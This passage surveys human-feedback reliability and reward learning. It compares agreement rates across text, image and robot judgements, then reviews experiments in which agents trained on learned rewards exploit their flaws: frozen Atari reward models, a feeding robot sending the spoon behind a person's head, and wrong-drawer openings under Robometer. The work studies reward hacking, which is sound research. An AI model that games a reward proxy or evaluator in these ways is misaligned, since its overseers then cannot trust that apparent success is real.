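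Wang and colleagues also describe the limits of their result. If the curve is unknown, or if judges never err and the curve is flat on both sides of a sudden jump, no amount of data can identify the best policy in some cases, such as the parcel robot's dilemma.

When no reward fits the preferences, training can instead aim for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy. One always exists if policies may choose at random. If every judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it picks each option a third of the time. Finding it amounts to training two copies of the system against each other. This is simplest when preferences depend only on the final state, as they do for a finished reply, and more complicated when they depend on the whole trajectory, as is common in robotics.

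So comparisons by themselves are not the main obstacle. The favourable result assumes that judges share the same standards and see everything that happened, and that the reward model can represent the true reward. Most of the problems elsewhere arise when these assumptions fail.

### What theory leaves to measurement

Mathematical results show that hidden differences among judges, partial observation and reward hacking can all occur in tasks that don't involve language. Siththaranjan and colleagues reproduced the Borda effect in a simulation whose only outputs were numbers between 0 and 1.

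These mathematical results cannot settle how large the difficulty is in practice. The impossibility theorem on hacking does not distinguish a proxy that leads to the best reply from one that ruins the policy. The theorem on heavy tails does not determine which reward models have them. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways annotators differ, but only data can show how much each matters for a given task.

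The theorems also don't show that language is consistently harder than other tasks. A finished reply avoids the ambiguity of step rewards and allows the simpler method of finding a von Neumann winner, but it also comes closer than a game of chance to meeting the conditions under which the KL penalty fails.

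## How reliably people judge text, images and robot behaviour

Many projects that collect human judgements report how often their judges agree. If people agreed much less about text than about images or robot behaviour, that would suggest that the difficulties of human feedback come from language.

### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, depends heavily on the number of options. Two raters guessing at random would agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method on text, researchers and hired labellers picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, which is still better than the 25% expected by chance.

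Chance-corrected agreement rescales the figure so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The four-way choices score (0.38 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.17. Raters who agree on 73% of two-way choices score 0.46. Two common versions of this score, Cohen's kappa for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for more, estimate the chance level from how often raters use each answer. This matters when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who mark 90% of replies as safe without reading them will agree on 82%.

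Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to ratings on a scale. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement you would get by shuffling all the ratings at random. On a 5-point scale, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 have a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16. Alpha also depends on the mix of items. If all the outputs are about equally good, shuffling the ratings barely changes the average disagreement, so alpha is low even when raters stay within a point of each other.

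No correction removes the effect of ties on measured agreement. Suppose 40% of pairs are too similar to rank, and raters recognise these and agree on 90% of the rest. If raters must always choose, they agree on about 74% of all pairs. If the study allows ties and discards them, agreement is 90%. If it counts a shared tie as agreement, agreement is 94%.

A pilot for *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) found that allowing ties raised agreement about images. But people differ in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, some experts never declared a tie while one did so on 25.7% of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

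### Agreement in three media

Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three language projects, but the rates measure agreement between different groups of people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The 63% comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers. Anthropic had chosen those crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, whereas the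 summarisation project kept only labellers who agreed with its researchers often enough.

Image studies report a similar spread. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 65.3% agreement among trained annotators and 71.2% among researchers. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports 78.1% for contractors with no special training in art. Kirstain and colleagues asked outside judges to predict which picture the prompt's writer had preferred, and the judges scored 68.0%. That score gives half a point when only one side declares a tie, which raises the chance level to 56.8%.

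For robots, *R2S-Eval* (2026) had three annotators compare 200 pairs of videos in each of two simulated settings. All three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. When three people split on a two-way choice, one of the three possible pairings of annotators still agrees, so the average agreement between two annotators is about 86% and 87%.

| Output | Source | Who agrees with whom | Raw | Corrected |
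| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat replies | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| Summaries | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Replies to instructions | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 73%, 77% | 0.45, 0.55 |
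| Images | Kirstain and colleagues | Outside judges with the user | 68% | 0.26 |
| Images | Xu and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 65% | 0.31 |
| Images | Wu and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 78% | 0.56 |
| Robot videos | *R2S-Eval* | Annotators with each other | 86%, 87% | 0.71, 0.73 |

Corrected for chance, agreement ranges from 0.26 to 0.55 for text and from 0.26 to 0.56 for images. The correction assumes a chance level of 50% except for the *Pick-a-Pic* row. On this evidence, people agree about text at least as much as they agree about images.

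Much of the variation in agreement comes from how close in quality the two images are. In Wu and colleagues' data, agreement was 93.1% for pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, but 65.2% for pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second figure is almost the same as the 65.3% that Xu and colleagues found with test images that all came from Stable Diffusion.

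Summaries follow the same pattern. Researchers in the 2020 summarisation study agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a person's, and about 65% of the hardest, which compared two summaries from the same trained model. So when both outputs come from the same system or closely related ones, agreement is about 65% in both media. This is probably the best like-for-like comparison available. It matters for training because a developer who collects new judgements as the policy improves is mostly collecting comparisons between the policy's own outputs.

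Annotators seem to agree more often on the robot videos, but a third of the pairs showed one successful attempt and one failed attempt, which is easy to judge. If the annotators agreed on all of those, they agreed on about 78% and 80% of the pairs where both robots succeeded or both failed. Those rates are still above 65%, though the annotators had a list of four criteria, including smoothness and control of force, and the videos compared different policies.

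Agreement also varies within a medium according to what raters must decide. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, reports human agreement of 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *RMB* (2024), student annotators agreed on 70% of judgements about which reply was more helpful and 86% about which was less harmful. For images, *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports kappas of 0.57 and 0.58 on two collections of captions and 0.33 on a collection of prompts. When its three annotators all disagreed, both systems being compared had typically produced relevant pictures.

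Clearer instructions can raise agreement a great deal. *BeaverTails* (2023) collected safety judgements about chatbot replies. Researchers and annotators at first disagreed about what made a reply harmless, including whether it had to be correct and how an assistant should discuss gun control. As the researchers revised the criteria and checked the work in batches, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators with written rubrics compared records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and their kappas ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

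Some high agreement figures come from removing hard cases. *Aligning Agents via Planning* paired strong attempts with weaker ones and kept only pairs on which AI judges gave consistent answers. *UVE* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 for AI-generated videos, but its researchers had first discarded every pair they could not judge with confidence. Such selection makes sense for a test set, but in RLHF the policy will keep producing outputs that people find hard to compare, and the reward model will still have to score them.

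Two studies can report different agreement rates for the same data. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives an average "convergence" of 76.5% for its own image comparisons and 59.9% for those of Wu and colleagues, who reported 78.1% agreement. The measures must differ, so a 15-point gap between a text study and an image study may also come only from different definitions. *HPSv3* also used only annotators who matched professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, which should raise agreement whatever the annotators judge.

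### Ratings against comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the comparisons that most RLHF projects use are more reliable than ratings. An earlier attempt to learn translation from the star ratings of an online shop's users had failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. They used 800 English machine translations of German talks. Sixteen students rated translations on a 5-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs, with the option of no preference.

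The result usually quoted from this study is an alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, but that difference appeared only after two rounds of processing:

| Treatment of the data | 5-point ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Adjust for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Also drop raters who contradict themselves | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Drop the most disputed translations instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |

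Because raters use the scale differently, the researchers subtracted each rater's average score and divided by that rater's standard deviation, so a harsh rater and a generous one could agree on which translations were above average. They also dropped inconsistent raters, using a different cut-off for each task, which left 8 of 16 people in the rating task and 5 of 14 in the comparison task. Comparisons did slightly better when the researchers removed disputed translations instead. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that comparisons are always more reliable than ratings, but it is weak evidence that ratings are better.

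*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found more agreement among experts with comparisons than with ratings. Each expert's rank correlation with the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of scores at either end of the scale from 10% to 81%. An adjustment like the one for translations might have reduced this problem, so the conflict between the two studies need not come from a difference between language and aesthetics.

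Whether ratings are reliable enough also depends on how much precision the developer needs. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three annotators scored each image on 5-point scales. They agreed exactly on about 25% of the samples and were within one point of each other on about 85%. That may be enough to separate a good image from a bad one, but not to rank two good ones.

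### Carelessness, taste and inability to tell

People may disagree because they are careless, because they want different things, or because they cannot tell which output is better. Collecting more votes helps when their mistakes are independent. When people want different things, voting only decides whose preference is used, and when most of them miss the same flaw, it can make the labels worse.

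A single agreement rate cannot separate these causes. In the summarisation study, taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Suppose everyone independently makes a mistake on 17% of pairs. Two people would then agree on about 72% of pairs, and a majority of three would agree with a fourth person on about 78%, close to the observed 77%. But the numbers would be the same if nobody made mistakes and a random 17% of people truly preferred the other summary in each pair.

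Asking the same person twice gives better evidence of why raters disagree. In the translation study, alpha averaged 0.51 between a rater's first and second answers to the same pair, compared with 0.24 between raters. Raters would agree perfectly with themselves if they differed only in fixed tastes, and no more often than with others if they shared the same taste but sometimes made mistakes. The results fall between these cases, so the raters were inconsistent and also differed from each other in stable ways. A stable difference could still come from misunderstanding the instructions, and an inconsistent answer could come from a close call instead of carelessness.

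*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of whether robots can adapt to individual people, uses repeated judgements for the same purpose. Participants choose suitable robot actions for scenes, some of which appear twice. The study treats differences between people as preferences and estimates noise only from cases where the same person answers a repeated scene differently. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes another approach with images, fitting a separate reward to each of 631 *Pick-a-Pic* users and testing it on 50 held-out choices per user. If personal rewards predict these choices better than one shared reward with the same amount of data, the users differ in taste, because random errors would not be predictable.

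People's tastes also differ outside language tasks. Casper and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh found distinct clusters of preferences when people compared the behaviour of simulated robots. Carelessness would not produce such clusters, because the people in each one share a pattern across many choices. With summaries, taste may matter less than the raw figures suggest, because the researchers in the 2020 study agreed in about 95% of cases after discussing the comparisons. Some may have deferred to a confident colleague, but discussion would probably not have settled so many cases if the researchers had simply liked different things.

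Carelessness depends mostly on working conditions. Casper and colleagues point out that companies often pay evaluators per example, which encourages them to rush, and that some evaluators now use chatbots to do the work. Attention checks catch only some of this carelessness. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers went through such checks, yet the average alpha (a measure of agreement) between one person's scores and the mean of the others' was only 0.32. When the researchers examined disagreements between the crowdworkers and an AI judge, they tended to agree with the AI, and they suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or time. The medium matters somewhat, since reading a long document takes more effort than looking at a picture, but watching a long robot video also takes patience.

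People's inability to spot a flaw is harder to detect, because those who miss the same flaw agree with each other. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested how often people miss planted errors in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One group of labellers summarised some aspect of a long passage and deliberately included a flaw that was hard to notice. Others then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw only 27% of the time, or 45% when they also saw critiques written by an AI. Casper and colleagues describe the study's evaluators as missing over half of the critical errors.

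Suppose each judge independently notices such a flaw 27% of the time, and those who miss it always prefer the flawed summary because it reads better. Two judges would then agree on about 61% of the pairs, even though each would be right only 27% of the time. That is not far below the published agreement rates for ordinary comparisons. A majority vote of three judges would be right about 18% of the time.

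The planted flaws were unusually well hidden, but the AI's critiques also changed judgements of ordinary summaries written by a model. Labellers found fault with 54% of these summaries without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticism may have been mistaken, though the people who had planted the flaws judged critiques made with and without help valid at about the same rate (71% and 73%).

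Judges of other media can also lack information, as the viewers of the simulated robotic hand did. In *Pick-a-Pic*, the outside judges could see both pictures but did not know what the user had in mind. They correctly predicted the user's preference 68.0% of the time, slightly less often than a model trained on other users' choices, which did so 70.5% of the time.

Of the three causes, inability to tell therefore depends most on the difficulty of the task, meaning how much of what matters people can see and how much work it takes to check. A video of a surgical robot might be harder to judge than many chat replies. How much taste matters depends on what developers ask people to judge. Two people may disagree about whether a reply is witty or a picture is attractive and still agree about whether an answer contains an arithmetic mistake or a robot has opened a door.

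### What people judge when they watch a clip

Judging incomplete behaviour is a bigger problem outside ordinary chat. A finished reply is complete, but a clip of a game or a robot usually starts and ends in the middle of the task. Most methods assume that people compare clips by *partial return*, the sum of the true rewards within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people pay more attention to *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions.

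When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from a given state. Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, and starts five steps away. If it drives two steps closer, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 3 more, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. If it drives two steps the wrong way, it has also lost 2 points but will lose at least 7 more, so its regret is 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, yet most people would prefer the first.

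The researchers tested the two accounts with people recruited online. The participants learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and played it. Reaching the destination was worth 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and could prefer one clip or answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed "can't tell" answers and all data from participants who showed poor understanding of the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

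Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. The average loss on held-out choices, calculated as in reward-model training, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. People also tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position, even when the difference in partial return was the same. Neither formula came close to predicting each choice, since a loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave the chosen clip a probability of only about 57%, against 54% for partial return. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because some answers were ties.

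The regret account also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The researchers tested this assumption fairly hard by deliberately choosing a game where bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was not. The assumption would be even weaker in a field where the judges are novices.

The distinction often doesn't matter for chat. Knox and colleagues show that the two accounts make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to a single question meet these conditions, but replies in the middle of a long conversation don't, because their value depends partly on how they affect the rest of the conversation. Comparing such replies poses the same problem as comparing clips that show only part of a robot's journey.

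### Human labels against synthetic ones

Researchers in games and robotics often use synthetic labels, which a program computes from the known reward. These labels are cheap and make experiments easy to repeat. But a program that always picks the clip with the higher return makes no careless errors, applies a single standard and takes into account everything that affects the reward. Adding random errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula makes mistakes more common on close pairs, as they are with people, but it still doesn't reproduce stable differences in taste or the tendency of most people to miss certain flaws.

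The choice of labelling rule matters even without those human failings. Suppose the delivery game gave a bonus of 1 point per step instead of a penalty of 1 point. If the bonus for arriving were no larger than what the van could earn by continuing, the best policy would be to avoid the destination and drive around forever. Labels based on regret would change because the best decisions would be different, but labels based on partial return would stay the same for any two clips of equal length, because the new rule adds the same amount to both.

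Knox and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 randomly generated versions of the game, using each rule to produce labels and then to learn from them. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. When they trained on human preferences instead, both rules always produced near-optimal behaviour with about 180 or more preferences, but regret succeeded more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the partial-return method, and without that batch, partial return did worse than a policy that moved at random. An experiment that generated its labels from partial return and then learned under the same assumption could not have revealed this mismatch between judge and model.

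*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many recent projects collect human preferences and mistakenly interpret them as if partial return had produced them. Two larger projects use human labels in robotics research. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides crowdsourced labels for control tasks that researchers had usually studied with computer-generated labels, and warns that final performance can vary considerably with the experimental set-up and the number of annotators. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people replaced the labelling program on two simulated tasks (pressing a button and opening a door). They supplied 500 comparisons per task and could not declare a tie.

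Both tasks are simple enough that a viewer can see whether the robot succeeded. Human labels would probably be closer to computed ones in these tasks than in tasks where success is hard to see, so good results with people here do not show that synthetic labels can replace human judgement elsewhere. Experiments with synthetic labels are still useful because the judge's errors are known exactly, so any remaining failure must come from the limited data, the reward model or the training of the policy.

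## Experiments in games and robotics

In games and simulated robotics, researchers usually know the true reward, which helps them find out why training failed. If the reward model's score rises while the true reward falls, the reward model is at fault. If both stay low, the agent has probably just failed to learn. In the older experiments, the reward model also receives only screen images or measurements such as joint angles, so language cannot explain its failures.

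### Learning from two-second clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The agents began by acting at random. Contractors read a short description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and said which clip was better, that the two were tied, or that they couldn't tell. Each pair took them three to five seconds. The reward model learned from their answers while the agent trained on the reward model's scores, and the contractors kept receiving clips of the agent's latest behaviour. The researchers blacked out the on-screen game score and hid the end of each game from the agent, since either could have given away the goal.

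With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better. The contractors had been told to prefer an Ant that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The games needed more feedback. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores, but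 the contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking. They had been told to judge only what happened in the clip, so this may be an example of Knox and colleagues' later finding that people also consider where a clip is leading.

Human and synthetic labels can be compared only roughly here, because each human result comes from a single run and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the control tasks. But the experiment shows that preference comparisons can teach fairly complicated behaviour. About 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, taught the hopping robot to do backflips. According to OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, and the result was less elegant.

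The story about the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from the same post. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. This is only an anecdote, without measurements, but it supports the idea that the judges' limited view caused the problem.

### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also fitted reward models only to comparisons gathered at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained agent moves at random, so it constantly misses the ball and almost never scores. The reward model therefore probably learned a lot about missing the ball and very little about winning a point from these early clips. The labels were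 synthetic and matched the game's score, so human error did not contribute to the failure.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied this problem in nine games. Their agents started by imitating an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

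Part of the trouble was the timing of rewards. A reward model can predict which of two clips is better even if it gives reward slightly too early or too late, because the timing error disappears when the rewards are summed over the whole clip. But an agent may be able to repeat the moment that earns reward without ever completing the event the reward was meant for.

When feedback continued during training, the agent's performance sometimes fell as its predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained errors. These drops were temporary because clips of the new behaviour soon received unfavourable labels. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Frozen reward models, which are common in chatbot projects, can therefore cause reward hacking even in tasks that involve no text.

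### Accurate reward models that reward the wrong things

A reward model can predict comparisons almost perfectly and still be useless for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They added different amounts of random movement to an expert policy and labelled every pair of the resulting trajectories by their true reward. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on the learned rewards.

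| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (largest dataset) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% | 97% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% | 98% |
| Scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% | 93% |

In the reaching task, good trajectories in the data happened to contain slightly faster joint movements. The reward model learned to reward these movements, and the trained arm folded itself and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. It gave the policy trained on it an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed people successfully,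 so the fault was in the reward model and not in the policy's training.

More data helped with feeding but hardly at all with the other two tasks. The number of comparisons is a little misleading, because the largest dataset consists of all possible pairs from only 324 trajectories, about eight times as many trajectories as in the smallest. The trajectories also all came from the same noisy expert. Even a very large dataset of this kind can contain almost no examples of a spoon behind someone's head.

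Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the reward model misused an input it needed, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In another test, Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the reward model. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

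The researchers also penalised the policy for departing from the behaviour in the training data, using a penalty similar to the KL penalty, but this made matters worse. The result is weak evidence about chatbots, because the researchers had to estimate the size of the departure with a separately trained classifier, and the agent exploited the classifier's errors as well. A language model assigns an exact probability to every text it produces, so its developers can calculate the penalty without a classifier.

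Fresh comparisons didn't solve the problem either. Over 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten new trajectories from the latest policy, added them to the data and continued training. The reward model predicted comparisons well, but the policy still did poorly. They describe this test as preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume that continuing feedback will work elsewhere as it did on Atari.

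The method did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the reward model no longer scored a bad policy much higher than a good one, and with 52,326 it scored the good one clearly higher. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. This suggests that the complexity of the goal matters. An itch-scratching robot has to touch the right place, move between touches and limit its force, and the reward model never learned that combination from the basic measurements. When the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved drastically.

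### Reward models that fail with a new agent

Even the simple running task can produce a bad reward model if the clips are too similar. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model alongside one HalfCheetah agent, froze it, and used it to train a second agent from scratch. They varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the first agent ran better but the second ran worse.

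They suggest that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running. But a new agent starts by flailing and needs a reward that increases as it progresses from flailing to running. This explanation also fits Tien and colleagues' better result with HalfCheetah, since their data ranged from expert to completely random movement.

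A small grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent spends most of its time there, so the comparisons contain little information about the outer room, and the reward model's scores for that room are nearly arbitrary. If one of those scores happens to be very high, a new agent may head for that square and earn almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent. Averaging reduces accidental high scores because they rarely occur in the same place in all five models. Averaging barely changed the first agent's performance, so a developer who tested only that agent would not have noticed the problem.

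The failure isn't inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applied the same test to repaired rewards for simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. New agents achieved near-optimal results in all three, though the glucose agent got worse when it trained for much longer than the original. One part of the problem may also be less severe for chatbots, because a developer training a second chatbot normally starts from a fluent pretrained model whose replies are already fairly similar to the ones people compared.

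### Reward models pretrained on video and language

The reward models in all these experiments were small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Those for Christiano's simulated robots had two layers of 64 units each. The reward models' mistakes could plausibly have come from their lack of any other information about the world.

Robot researchers have since begun to build reward models from large vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of images and text. A prominent example is Robometer, presented in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robots. Given a video and a written instruction, Robometer predicts for each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. During training, it also learned to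 predict which of two videos showed an instruction being carried out better.

A program, not a human judge, generated those comparisons by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one, a video of the requested task with a video of another task, or a normal video with one that partly ran backwards. Robometer uses pairwise comparisons, as RLHF does, but people contribute only indirectly, through the demonstrations and the records of which attempts succeeded.

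The comparisons still made a large difference. The researchers measured how well Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship to the correct ranking. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. A network with a different design and no pretrained vision-language model scored 0.01 even with all the data. It was also much smaller, at 500 million parameters, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

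Pretraining on general images and text was not enough either. On a separate dataset of robot failures, the original vision-language model scored 0.10 after fine-tuning on 11,000 examples. Robometer scored 0.44 without fine-tuning and 0.80 with it. Its earlier training on robot data, including failed attempts, evidently helped a great deal.

A single reward model can serve many tasks without new comparisons for each. On a real robot arm, 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. Training with RoboReward, a competing model, raised it to only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. *Large Reward Models* (2026), which also adapts a vision-language model to score robot videos, reports improvements on four real-world tasks with two kinds of robot.

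But Robometer has a version of the same weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before this training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one, the upper drawer, in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training with the true reward, the simulator's own record of success, raised them by 13.9 and 1.6 points. On a real robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward.

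Both rates can rise even if Robometer never scores opening the wrong drawer higher than opening the right one. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer 17% of the time, the wrong one 14% of the time and neither the rest of the time. The reward model gives 0.6 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for opening neither. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy opens the right drawer 30% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores higher than opening neither, which is the robot's usual failure.

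An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal this problem, as it did not for Tien and colleagues. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, because most failed attempts achieved very little. It scored a random success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Measuring how far the policy had moved from its starting point would not have revealed the problem either, since policies trained with harmless rewards had moved about as far.

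Luo and colleagues used their explanation to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would lead to more mistakes in a second task, where a robot had to stack the correct cube. In that arrangement the robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two the mistake disappeared. In the drawer task, they removed the incentive to open the wrong drawer by re-rendering the video before scoring each attempt, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position. This requires a simulator or some other way to edit the scene.

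This failure involves language more than the Pong example does. Robometer has to identify the middle drawer from a written instruction, and Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models are known to interpret such spatial references poorly. But training would have amplified the mistake in the same way if the reward model had confused two drawers for a reason unrelated to language.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked complete attempts well enough to select good training data. Their frame-by-frame scores were less reliable because they tended to track elapsed time instead of the robot's progress. Time and progress increase together in successful demonstrations, and Robometer's training labels a frame halfway through a demonstration as 50% progress. The reversed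 videos are meant to teach it that a robot can lose progress.

None of the 27 systems gave any signal when the camera angle hid the part of the scene that decided success. A robotic hand that blocks the view could therefore cause trouble for an automatic judge, as it did for the contractors in 2017. Luo and colleagues also kept Robometer frozen while the robot trained, so nobody corrected its scores as the wrong-drawer attempts became more frequent. Pretraining has reduced the need for feedback on each new task, but a developer who stops collecting feedback altogether loses the correction that worked on Atari.

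### What synthetic labels leave out

The Pong rallies, the frozen Atari rewards, the spinning arm and the failures with new agents all occurred with synthetic labels, so they cannot show how much worse human error and disagreement would make the problem.

Ibarz and colleagues compared labels from human contractors with synthetic ones. Human labels led to better play in one game and clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added random errors to synthetic labels at similar rates, play worsened little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

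In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. Random errors don't explain these results. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The contractors weren't obviously wrong to dislike deaths. The score is a convenient true reward for an experiment, but people may reasonably want something else from a game, and this difference counts as a failure when results are compared with the score.

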